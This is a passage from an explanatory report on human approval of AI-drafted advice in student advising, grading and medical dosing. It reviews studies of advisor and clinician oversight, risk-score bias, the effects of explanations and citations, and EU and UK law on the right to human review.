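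In the same draft, the agents wrote that certain consequences "may" follow, because the handbook did not settle the matter. One advisor mistook this uncertainty for incorrect information and gave the draft 1 out of 5 for accuracy. Another accepted that it was accurate but found a summary full of maybes useless, and a third said he used such language himself all the time. If advisors dislike hedges, some will edit them out, and the student will then receive a firmer answer than the rules support. A draft could avoid this by stating exactly what is unclear and whom to ask: "The handbook doesn't say whether a C+ counts as a fail here, so ask the graduate office before Friday."

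The advisors also disagreed about the private notes. One was delighted that the system flagged gaps in its information, but two professors found that the notes only repeated the draft, and one of them called reading the notes a waste of time. Advisors also had more to review when the system wrote long answers to questions it couldn't settle. Before trying the system, one professor had said that even a 1 per cent error rate would make a chatbot useless to him, because sorting out the one bad case would take longer than he saved on the rest. He thought such tools would be most useful if students used them directly, with a warning and no advisor involved.

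Trying AdvisingWise brought the advisors' opinions closer together. Five rated it 4 out of 5 and three rated it 3. The two who had rated AI chatbots lowest beforehand gave AdvisingWise a higher score, and the two who had given chatbots full marks gave it a lower one. Half said their worries had eased.

These results don't show that the advisors would catch a wrong answer. No real students took part, and the researchers, unlike Biro's team in the study of the doctors' inbox, planted no errors, so the study did not measure how often advisors catch them. It had to measure "perceived accuracy", or how far the advisors trusted an answer, because some of them, especially the professors, did not know the university's rules well enough to judge. If one of these advisors clicks "approve", that confirms only that the answer sounds right. A college could send policy questions to staff advisors and leave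 questions about careers and course choice to professors, who know more about them.

Efficient answers may also reduce a college's contact with its students. One professor feared that if undergraduates no longer had to ask about rules, they would stop talking to advisors at all. A student who emails an advisor about a deadline may mention that he is working nights. That conversation is less likely if an agent answers him in seconds, even if an advisor approves the answer.

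### What advisors add to an alert

Evidence on whether an advisor's judgement helps students has to come from a simpler kind of system. Georgia State University tested its risk-score alerts, together with more intensive advising, in a randomised trial that began in 2016. The trial there included 1,037 new students, all from low-income families or the first in their family to attend college. About half got specially trained advisors, who followed up alerts, reviewed degree plans regularly and had about 150 students each, half the university's usual number.

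*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four years, these students had grade averages 0.16 points higher than the control group's and had earned six more credits. Ithaka S+R's independent evaluation of the trial, *MAAPS Advising Experiment*, reports that 68 per cent of them had graduated after six years, compared with 61 per cent of the control group.

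These gains can't be credited to the algorithm alone. According to Dutta, Georgia State had been tracking all its undergraduates for warning signs since 2012, so the control group's advisors probably received alerts too. If so, much of the benefit came from giving students more time with an advisor.

Ten other universities ran the same programme, and none showed a significant gain after six years. Across all 10,037 students analysed, 70 per cent graduated in both the programme and control groups. Ithaka S+R counted a difference as significant if p was below 0.10, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 10 per cent of the time. With two outcomes at each of 11 universities, about two of the 22 comparisons should pass that threshold by chance, and two did. One was the graduation gain at Georgia State. The other was a worse result for students in the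 programme at the University of California, Riverside, where 80 per cent had graduated or were still enrolled, against 85 per cent of the control group.

The Georgia State result is statistically significant (p = 0.018), but if the programme did nothing anywhere, there would still be an 18 per cent chance of at least one of the 11 universities showing a graduation gap that large (1 − 0.982¹¹). There is reason to take the result more seriously than that suggests, because Georgia State had designed the programme as an extension of its own advising and ran it for six years, while the others stopped after three. Ithaka S+R's *Findings from MAAPS* adds that the others struggled to set up early-warning data and lost many advisors. According to the four-year edition of Ithaka S+R's *MAAPS Advising Experiment*, Oregon State and Purdue also had significant or nearly significant results on secondary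 measures after two and a half years, but neither went on to show a significant effect on graduation. A college that buys the software but keeps its old caseloads should expect no change, which was the average result.

### Did the advisors know something the algorithm didn't?

Schechtman and colleagues, two of whom work at Georgia State, used advisors' logs of 5,269 meetings to look for what the advisors contributed. In the logs, the advisors ticked which of 20 interventions they had made, such as correcting a schedule or sending the student to an instructor, and often added a comment.

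The researchers call an intervention expertly targeted if it improves the student's outcome, the advisor chose it because of something the algorithm could not see, and it helps this student more because of that fact. For example, one advisor arranged a timetable with classrooms close together for a student whose health condition made walking difficult. If the student did better as a result, the timetable meets all three conditions, since most students would gain nothing from such an arrangement.

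To test for this, the researchers paired students who looked nearly identical in the administrative data. If an intervention had no connection with later grades beyond what those data explained, it should not matter which student in a pair received it. So they randomly swapped the interventions within pairs many times and compared the results with the real records. If J of K shuffled versions match interventions to outcomes better than the real records do, the p-value is (J + 1)/(K + 1). A small p-value means that the advisors' choices contained information about students' results that the data lacked.

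Five of the 20 types of intervention passed. Helping with a degree plan was associated with high grades, and recommending a schedule was associated with returning the next term. Correcting a schedule, warning about progress towards the degree and telling the student to make an appointment were all associated with lower grades. These five types accounted for 5,615 of the 8,385 interventions in the cleaned data, so Schechtman and colleagues estimate that advisors plausibly targeted two in three interventions using context that the algorithm lacked.

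That estimate counts every use of an intervention that passed, including routine ones such as recommending a schedule, which advisors did for most students by default. The test also gave its hypothetical algorithm very little data. The students' risk scores no longer existed, so the researchers matched students mainly on what the university knew at enrolment, such as high school grades and test scores. An advisor who warned a student after reading last term's results could therefore appear to have special insight, even though Georgia State's real alerts track students' progress every day.

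Schechtman and colleagues show mathematically why the logs could not prove advisors' expertise, even with better data. If advisors at two universities spot the same struggling students, and their warnings help some students at one university but none at the other, both can produce identical records, in which students who received warnings earn lower grades than those who did not. The positive results have the same weakness, because a student who asks for help with next term's schedule was probably going to return anyway. The researchers suggest that future trials assign advisors to students at random, which would help separate the advisor's effect from the software's.

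The comments are more persuasive than the statistics, though they too include only what advisors chose to write down. Advisors knew which students had nowhere permanent to live, were at college only to please a father or planned to transfer. But many of their reasons were ordinary. Of the 166 reasons the researchers found for telling a student to make an appointment, 109 were signs of low engagement, typically a missed appointment or none booked. Software with access to the advisors' calendars could detect those signs, giving advisors more time to talk with students about things they would tell only a person.

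### A score without a plan

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System used more than 40 facts about each pupil to calculate a risk score for children in grades 6 to 9. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state never told schools how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what they did. According to Schechtman and colleagues, Perdomo and colleagues found only small effects on pupils. Perdomo's team used a regression discontinuity design, comparing pupils just above a cut-off with those just below it. The two groups are almost alike except for their risk label, so any later difference between them probably comes from the label.

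The contrast with Georgia State fits the idea that alerts work through the people who respond to them, but it can't prove this because the two programmes differed in student age, support offered and study method. The design also measures the effect only on pupils near the cut-off, and without records nobody can tell whether teachers ignored the scores or acted on them to no effect. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence that early-warning systems elsewhere reduced chronic absence and course failure.

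A multi-agent system should log the human response as carefully as the agents' steps. Agents that draft an action at least give staff something definite to do about a score. But if a college records only that an advisor approved the email, then, like Wisconsin, it won't know whether anyone helped the student.

### How a risk score can steer students

A risk score can also push students out of a subject without anyone intending it. The Markup's *Texas A&M Drops Race from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation* (2021) described data from public universities that used Navigate, EAB's advising software. Its algorithms rated Black students high risk two to four times as often as white students, and nearly all the universities examined used race as an explicit input. The score is meant to predict how likely students are to drop out if they stay in their chosen major, so changing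 majors looks like the natural remedy.

Advisor sign-off does not remove this kind of bias by itself. Suppose a score flags 10 per cent of white students and 30 per cent of Black students, and agents draft an email to each flagged student suggesting another major. If advisors approve every draft and one in five recipients follows the advice, 2 per cent of white students and 6 per cent of Black students leave their subject. If careful advisors instead reject half the drafts in each group, the figures fall to 1 and 3 per cent. Black students are still three times as likely to leave, even though no advisor has treated anyone differently. An advisor who sees one case at a time cannot notice this, so someone has to count the approved changes of major by race and income.

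Dropping race from the model, as Georgia State does, helps only partly, because other facts can carry much of the same information. Income is even harder to remove. Advisors' comments at Georgia State mention a student who had lost his place in his courses for not paying and had no books. A bad term caused by lack of money looks the same on a transcript as one caused by lack of ability. Dutta writes that in some of these cases Georgia State gives a small grant to students who are on track academically but owe a modest balance, which a planning agent that can choose only between majors could not propose.

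The same alert can lead to extra help instead, so what a college does after an alert matters at least as much as whom it flags. In the Georgia State trial, the graduation rate among Black students was 70 per cent with the programme and 55 per cent without it, while for other students it was 69 and 68 per cent. Ithaka S+R suggests that this is partly because Black students had more contact with their advisors, but the difference was small, about 23 contacts over four years against 21. Black students also started further behind and so had more to gain.

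Ithaka S+R also looked for steering at Georgia State and found no sign of it. In spring 2020, 16 per cent of Black students in the trial were majoring in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, the same share as other students. This is reassuring, but comparing students' first majors with their later ones would give stronger evidence. If a larger share of Black students had started in those subjects, some could have been steered away from them even though the shares were equal four years later.

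### What the nursing student's advisor has to find out

The agents' case for public health rests on past students with grades like the nursing student's. That comparison can mislead even if every number in it is right. Take 100 such students, all of whom start in nursing:

| What they did | Students | Graduated | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left college before they could change major | 40 | 0 | 0% |
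| Stayed in nursing | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Changed to public health | 20 | 15 | 75% |

In this invented example, changing major made no difference to students who remained at college. But the university's records list the first two groups together as nursing students, and only 30 of those 80 (38 per cent) graduated. An agent using these records will estimate that moving to public health doubles the chance of a degree. Critics found a similar flaw in Purdue University's claims for Course Signals, an early-warning system. Dutta recounts their objection that students who took more courses with the system had necessarily stayed longer.

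This problem is worse when a college has had few similar students. A nursing programme, for example, may have had only a handful who failed pharmacology and barely passed anatomy. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* describes how small school districts borrow data from others when they have too little of their own. A college that does the same may compare a student with people who faced different rules. The student's advisor should therefore be able to see how many past students the comparison includes and where they studied.

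Only the student can supply most of the remaining information. His advisor needs to ask why his grades fell and whether the cause remains. He will say that he was working nights and has stopped, so the bad term is a poor guide to the next one. She also needs to know whether he still wants to be a nurse, whether he can afford to repeat pharmacology, and whether he understands that he would lose his place if he failed again. If he had been sleeping well and studying hard when he failed, the agents' proposal might be good advice.

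Some Georgia State advisors reasoned this way. One student wanted to withdraw from economics after scoring 40 per cent in the first exam. The advisor established that the student hadn't studied, checked that credits earned before college would keep the degree on schedule, and agreed to the withdrawal, but warned that another would mean summer classes. When a pre-nursing student was struggling with maths, an advisor noted, "Without being discouraging, I explained the GPA requirements," and left the choice to the student. Advisors didn't always defer to students. One pressed a student who wanted a break from maths to take the course anyway, because putting it off would have delayed the degree.

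Some evidence suggests that advisors would often disagree with a machine's choice of major. In an earlier study by Lekan and Pardos, which Jiang and colleagues cite, advisors found ChatGPT's suggestions for majors helpful but agreed with them only 33 per cent of the time. The study tested a single, older model, and current systems may well do better. Still, a college whose advisors approve nearly every change of major that its agents propose should check whether the proposals are really that good.

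Some of what the student tells his advisor has to reach the system, or the agents will propose public health again next term. Schechtman and colleagues point out that collecting more data about students' lives raises privacy concerns that a conversation avoids. The advisor doesn't have to record the night shifts. A dated entry such as "Cause of low grades discussed and no longer present; student is staying in nursing" would be enough to stop the agents from repeating the recommendation.

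### When a teacher approves a mark

Teachers who approve AI-drafted marks have an advantage over advisors because most of the information they need is in the student's work. A teacher can mark an essay before looking at the proposed mark and then compare the two, which takes no longer than ordinary marking. Doing this for every essay would lose all the time the system saves, so she would have to do it for a sample.

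A small sample can miss frequent errors. Suppose agents mark 120 essays and get 10 per cent of them wrong by a whole grade. If the teacher marks 12 at random, she has a 72 per cent chance of finding at least one of the errors (1 − 0.9¹²). Marking 30 raises the chance to about 96 per cent and, at ten minutes an essay, takes five hours instead of the 20 needed for all 120. If she finds an error, she should do more than correct that essay, because the same fault probably affects others she hasn't read.

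She should check the mark separately from the comments. Like some of Biro's physicians, she could improve the wording and miss the error, for example by softening a harsh comment without checking whether the mark is right. She also can't rely on students' requests for rescoring to catch mistakes, because students whose marks are too high have good reason to keep quiet.

A wrong mark can also do harm outside the classroom. If an agent proposed the nursing student's bare pass in anatomy and a tired teacher approved it without reviewing it, the advising agents would later treat it as a fact about his ability. His advisor could check the email against the transcript and still miss the error, because both would reflect the same wrong mark.

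## Explaining the evidence in plain language

A doctor needs an explanation before she approves a recommendation, and her patient needs one before acting on it. One paragraph from a writing agent may not serve both, because the doctor is looking for mistakes and the patient wants to know what to do and whether she has another choice. If the patient later thinks the decision was wrong, she will need information to contest it, such as the facts it relied on and the name of the person who approved it.

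### Why one text rarely works for everyone

In the warfarin case, the doctor will find an error most easily if the weakest points come first. The blood test is 19 days old, nobody knows whether the woman has been eating, and one agent objected. The same list might frighten the woman into stopping warfarin, which could cause a clot because she has an artificial heart valve. She needs to see what each option would mean for her week. She can take a smaller dose of warfarin and have a blood test on Thursday, or collect a different antibiotic and perhaps keep her warfarin dose the same.

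A text short enough to help her choose has to omit most of the evidence, and a later complaint may depend on what was left out. An institution that expects complaints may also write defensively. For example, a college's email to the nursing student could cite three policies without telling him plainly that he can stay in nursing.

A doctoral thesis by Sun (2026), *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes three easily confused qualities of explanations. An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output, plausible if people find it coherent, and useful if it helps them do what they are trying to do. The woman can choose well without a faithful account of what the agents did, as long as the medical reason she receives is true. Someone contesting a decision needs a faithful explanation much more. Suppose the student's email says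 the agents proposed public health because 44 of his credits would count, but the proposal actually depended on a comparison with past students. He could then prove the credit count wrong without changing the proposal.

### Do explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice?

Jabbour and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in *JAMA* in December 2023, using a model that reads medical images, not a language model. According to OR Manager's *Study* (2023), 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged real cases of respiratory failure. Half saw the model's decision with an explanation, and the rest saw only the decision. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a standard model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the clinicians' baseline.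 A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reverse that drop.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes explanations that highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The highlighting revealed the bias to anyone who could interpret it, but the clinicians may not have looked closely, or may not have understood what it implied. Highlighting shows which areas influenced a model's output, but the clinician still has to work out why.

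Highlighting the parts of an image that most influenced an AI may add little, even when the model is sound. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5 per cent accurate on their own and 87.7 per cent accurate with an AI's prediction. Adding a map of the most influential areas raised accuracy to 88.5 per cent, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

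Language models can give their reasons in words, which should be easier to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI, and the others received advice from GPT-4, a single model, in one of three formats.

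| What the radiologist saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25 to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63 to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

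Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians recognise the model's errors. The last column supports this only when reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. The figure for reasoning is also imprecise, because GPT-4 with reasoning was wrong in only four cases.

Part of the benefit came from better advice. GPT-4 got one more case in 20 right when it reasoned step by step, which could account for up to four or five points of the 7.2-point gap between the reasoning group and the bare-diagnosis group. The reasoning group still did better after a statistical correction for GPT-4's errors. But its advantage disappeared when the researchers analyzed only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format.

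The radiologists also don't seem to have checked the reasoning closely. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, they followed it 91 per cent of the time if the reasoning was sound and 94 per cent of the time if it was faulty.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list did poorly because seeing named options makes people less likely to think of others. If a sign-off screen offers the woman's doctor 4 mg, 4.5 mg or a different antibiotic, the doctor could forget that ordering a blood test today is also possible. Adding a fourth option, "I need more information first", would remind the doctor.

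### When a source seems to support the answer

Citations should make an answer easy to check, provided the sources support the answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, using CORA, an agentic system for skin conditions. One model searches guidelines and textbooks, then searches up to twice more if it judges that it hasn't found enough. Another model then answers the question and lists the passages it used.

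Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer and sources, rated whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

The physicians judged 61 per cent of the individual sources supportive. For 80 per cent of the questions that three physicians rated, a majority found at least one supportive source. CORA answered 93 per cent of the questions with such a source correctly, compared with 66 per cent of the rest, so a source that seems to support an answer is a sign that the answer is correct. But these figures imply that about 11 of CORA's 24 wrong answers also had a source that seemed to support them.

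The physicians' reactions to apparent support mattered most when they and CORA disagreed.

| Situation | No source seemed to support CORA | At least one source did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to the right answer | 34% (17 of 50) | 77% (93 of 121) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 92% (23 of 25) | 35% (8 of 23) |

The bottom row covers only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign good and bad sources at random. A physician who was already inclined to switch may have rated the source more generously. The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations.

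Suppose the citations did cause these differences, and let q be the share of such disagreements in which the system is right. A source that seems supportive then adds about 0.43q good switches and 0.57(1 − q) bad ones, so it does more good than harm only if q is above 0.57. In the study, q was 0.78. It could be much lower for the woman's doctor once she has phoned and learned that her patient is hardly eating, because she then knows something the agents don't. An impressive citation could lead her to disregard it.

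Her practice's protocol allows a cut to 4 mg, but it doesn't establish that 4 mg is right for someone who has stopped eating. Chanda and colleagues suggest that systems show whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject, flag weak searches, and require a check before a physician revises an answer. They did not test these designs. A simple version would quote the relevant sentence beside the claim it supports, so the doctor can see how little it covers.

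### Does a fluent explanation win trust without improving decisions?

Critics of AI explanations often argue that fluent text increases people's trust in a system without improving their decisions. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the clearest evidence for the increase in trust. In the study, 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated how much they trusted the answers. Some answers came with one or five citations, and some of those citations were links chosen at random from other people's questions.

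People trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, though they trusted answers with relevant citations most. Five citations earned no more trust than one. People used their mouse to check the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or just under 10 per cent. Those who checked more tended to trust the answers less, but they may have checked because they already had doubts.

*AI Consilium* cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

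*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined what people do when they can read the evidence for themselves, which neither earlier result shows. In the study, 208 lay people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. The AI was wrong on half of the eight claims. Everyone could open two evidence documents, and two of the three groups also got an explanation in words.

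In this experiment, people rated the explanations more helpful than a bare verdict (3.8 to 3.9 out of 5, against 3.3), but they did not trust the AI more. The explanations did not improve their decisions either. People used wrong verdicts 32 to 39 per cent of the time with an explanation and 36 per cent without, a difference that could be chance. Participants with no explanation opened all the evidence 83 per cent of the time, compared with 55 to 57 per cent for those who had one. Easy access to the evidence may have limited the harm, but a patient who gets only a message has no documents to open.

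The radiologists' results suggest that some explanation formats improve average accuracy. Explanations can also help readers catch mistakes. One of Warren's participants wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." It is therefore too strong to say that explanations only raise trust. The better-supported concern is that they do little to help people reject wrong advice, and that people may read them instead of looking at the evidence.

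A hospital can test whether its explanations inform doctors or just reassure them. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a way to do this with a model that proposes insulin doses. Clinicians first chose a dose on their own, then saw the AI's dose, and then saw it with an explanation. In ten cases, the researchers scrambled the explanation so that it gave the wrong reasons, and didn't tell the clinicians. If doctors are as confident after seeing scrambled reasons as after seeing real ones, the explanations are persuading them without informing them.

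### What patients and students understand

Patients have said they want explanations, but they may not understand them. Richardson, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, held focus groups with 87 patients in 2019 and 2020. Participants wanted to see the reasons behind an AI's recommendation and to dispute or correct it. One had found procedures in their online record that never took place. This is a good reason to list the information a recommendation is based on, since the patient may be the only person who can spot an error. Nearly half of the participants had worked in healthcare or health science, so other patients may find it harder to judge the reasons they receive.

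In Warren's experiment, some participants found explanations of the AI's uncertainty contradictory because the text listed points that raised its certainty next to points that lowered it. Others found evidence more credible when it contained statistics, even though they were not told where the numbers came from. These reactions suggest that a message to the woman should say what nobody knows and what she should do about it, which is more useful than telling her the system is 72 per cent confident.

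Neither Ding's nor Warren's team measured whether people could say afterwards what an explanation meant, and neither studied students receiving course advice. Yu warns that an institution can issue a disclosure that nobody understands. Clinicians already have a way to check understanding, called teach-back, in which the patient repeats the plan in her own words. The practice could ask the woman what she will take tonight and what would make her ring. A college could show a draft email to ten students and ask, "Is this person still in the nursing programme?" If three wrongly say no, the email needs rewriting, even if it is accurate.

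### The parts of a usable explanation

A patient or student needs to know what is proposed, which facts and sources support it, what is uncertain, what the alternatives are, who approved it and how to ask for a review. The table shows a poor message to the woman and a usable one. Both assume that her doctor has approved 4 mg but has not reached her by phone.

| Part | Poor version | Usable version |
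|---|---|---|
| Proposal | We have updated your warfarin plan for your safety. | Take 4 mg of warfarin tonight instead of 5 mg, and every evening until we ring you about Thursday's blood test. Do not stop taking it. |
| Facts used | Our AI reviewed your medical history. | The antibiotic you started yesterday makes warfarin stronger, so you could bleed more easily. Your last clotting test was 19 days ago, before the infection. |
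| Source | This follows the latest guidelines. | Our practice's warfarin guide allows a cut of 10 to 20 per cent with this antibiotic. Yours is 20 per cent. |
| Uncertainty | Individual results may vary. | We don't know your clotting level now, or whether you are eating normally. If you are eating less than usual, ring us before you take tonight's tablet. |
| Alternatives | None given. | A different antibiotic might let you stay on 5 mg. Ring us today if you would like to discuss it. |
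| Approval | Our care team has verified this plan. | A computer system suggested this dose. Dr Shah checked your record and approved it this afternoon. |
| Review | Please do not reply to this message. | To have a doctor look at this again, ring the practice and say "warfarin review". A doctor will ring you back before 8 pm. |

A real message would also list the signs of bleeding that need emergency care. Only the usable version includes a question about the woman's eating and instructions on when to ring, though the poor version is shorter, reads smoothly and could be mostly true. The usable version also avoids the vague hedging that some advisors disliked in AdvisingWise's drafts.

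The line about approval follows Yu's advice that a disclosure should explain what the AI does in a patient's care, not just that the institution uses AI. That line would be dishonest if Dr Shah had only clicked "approve", so the practice should take the wording from the decision record, not from the writing agent.

The student's email has to do more for his feelings, and it can leave the decision open. His advisor could write:

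> Dear Daniel,
>
> You are still in the nursing programme, and your major won't change unless you ask for it. I'd like to talk with you before registration closes on 14 November.
>
> Your transcript shows that you failed pharmacology and narrowly passed anatomy. Under the programme handbook, a second failure in a required course would cost you your place. You could stay in nursing and repeat pharmacology, and I can help you find tutoring. You could also move to public health, where 44 of your 52 credits would count.
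>
> Our advising software suggested public health after comparing you with 31 past students who had similar grades. It doesn't know why your grades fell, and neither do I. If something got in the way that term and has since changed, the comparison may say little about you.
>
> I have read your transcript, but I won't recommend either option until we've talked. Could you come in on Tuesday at 2? If you would like a different advisor to look at this, write to the advising office and someone will answer within five working days. Only the progression committee can decide whether a student keeps a place in nursing, and the office can tell you how to appeal to it.
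>
> Maria Lopez, academic advisor

The email begins with his current status because a worried student may stop reading after the first bad sentence. It gives the size of the comparison group so he can see how weak the evidence may be, and it keeps the software's suggestion separate from the advisor's opinion. It leaves out his risk score because it wouldn't help him choose. If he later contests a decision, the college should give him the score and the reasons behind it.

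### What the law requires people to explain

In the United States, federal law excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is the main one here: the software must be intended to let a health professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the final guidance the FDA issued in January, gives the agency's current interpretation. The guidance is not binding. Software that fails the fourth criterion is still legal, but it remains a device under the FDA's rules.

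The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the medical information the software needs and explain, in plain language, how the developers built and validated the algorithm. According to the National Law Review, the output should also include context about the individual patient. For the woman's doctor, that would include the age of the blood test.

Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review its recommendation independently. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has not clarified which decisions count as time-critical. People could argue about whether a warfarin dose that needs approval before tonight's tablet is one of them. Software that makes recommendations directly to patients also counts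 as a device, so the practice's system would lose the exemption if its agents sent the woman a dose recommendation without going through her doctor.

This test requires only that a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation, which is a much weaker requirement than catching errors. The clinicians in the *JAMA* experiment could see an explanation of the biased model and still did badly.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made using AI. It covers decisions that a deployer, such as a college, makes on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements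 of the decision. The right applies even if a human approved the decision, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

The right is limited to Annex III, so it would probably cover the nursing student if his college were in the EU. It probably wouldn't cover the woman, because dosing software normally falls under Annex I. The student might still have difficulty using the right at first, since the college could say that an email suggesting public health is advice and not a decision. If the college forced him out of nursing, the right would apply much more clearly.

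It is also unclear when students can start using Article 86. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the recent postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. But the rules defining high-risk systems are in the postponed part, so a college could argue that the right has no effect before 2 December 2027. A college that already keeps a decision record would lose little by answering students' requests under Article 86 now.

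The GDPR provides another route through its right of access, which includes meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but providing a complex formula would not. An organisation that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

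This part of the right applies only to decisions that are automated in the sense of GDPR Article 22, so it may not cover a case where a person has genuinely reviewed and approved the decision. The woman and the student could still ask for copies of their personal data.

The court's suggestion is useful even where the law doesn't require it. The student could learn more from "with a pass in pharmacology, the software would not have suggested a change of major" than from a page about the model. To check that claim, the college would have to rerun the agents several times with only that grade changed.

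## Taking a patient's or student's request for human review

The email the nursing student's advisor could write offers him a different advisor. His college would probably be making that offer voluntarily, because European law gives people a right to human intervention only when a decision is in effect fully automated, and an advisor signed off on his. The woman on warfarin is in the same position, because her doctor approved the dose.

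### A right that depends on the machine deciding alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to some automated decisions. In *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right*, van Kolfschooten (2024) explains that the right applies only when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it affects the person legally or in a similarly significant way.

An institution may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A decision based on health data requires explicit consent or a substantial public interest. When the institution relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own safeguards. Van Kolfschooten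 doubts that consent protects patients much, because they may have no other way to get treatment and the GDPR doesn't require the hospital to offer an alternative.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for breaking this article, and Uber has appealed. Uber's system suspended drivers with low ratings or suspected fraud, and sometimes closed their accounts permanently, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). No person had assessed the cases, so the decisions easily met the article's condition that they be "solely" automated. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* warns that a nominal review, or routine approval of whatever the system recommends, is unlikely to count as meaningful human intervention.

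European data protection authorities hold that human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR only if it is meaningful, which requires that the person have the competence and authority to change the outcome. The EU Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. It treated the score itself as a decision, even though a bank made the final choice, because a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". By analogy, if advisors nearly always approve the agents' recommendations to change a student's major, those recommendations might count as decisions.

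Van Kolfschooten considers such a reading possible but leaves the question open for tools that assist clinicians, because the answer depends on how much weight the clinician gives the output in each case. A high approval rate wouldn't establish that weight, since the proposals may simply be good.

If the sign-off was genuine, the student loses his rights to human intervention, to give his side and to contest the decision. Losing the first is reasonable, because a person has already judged the case. But his advisor judged it from a transcript that doesn't mention his night shifts, and he never got to give his side. He could argue that her approval was too hasty to count, but the college holds the evidence for that, such as how long she had the draft open, in its decision record.

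The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the change would abandon the current structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions. An April compromise text, described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), kept the prohibition but clarified that a company may rely on the contract exception even where a person could have taken the decision instead. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that member states agreed a negotiating position on the wider package in October, but that talks can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its own. The existing Article 22 therefore still applied in November 2026.

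### The United Kingdom, the United States and the colleges' own rules

The United Kingdom loosened its rules on automated decisions on 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22. The new articles allow far more automated decisions as long as the organisation provides safeguards, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* says that decisions using health data or other sensitive categories remain under tighter limits. Those limits would cover the woman's dose and a note about the student's health, but not his grades.

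The new articles have the same gap, because they apply only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* says that, for employers, meaningful involvement requires someone who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. The ICO (2026), which enforces UK data protection law, has found evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Its detailed guidance was still a draft in August, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* predicted that the statutory code to follow would not take effect before 2027.

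Since 19 June 2026, UK organisations have also had to follow a statutory procedure for complaints about their use of personal data, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. The student could use it to complain that the college misused his records, but it doesn't entitle him to a new decision about his major.

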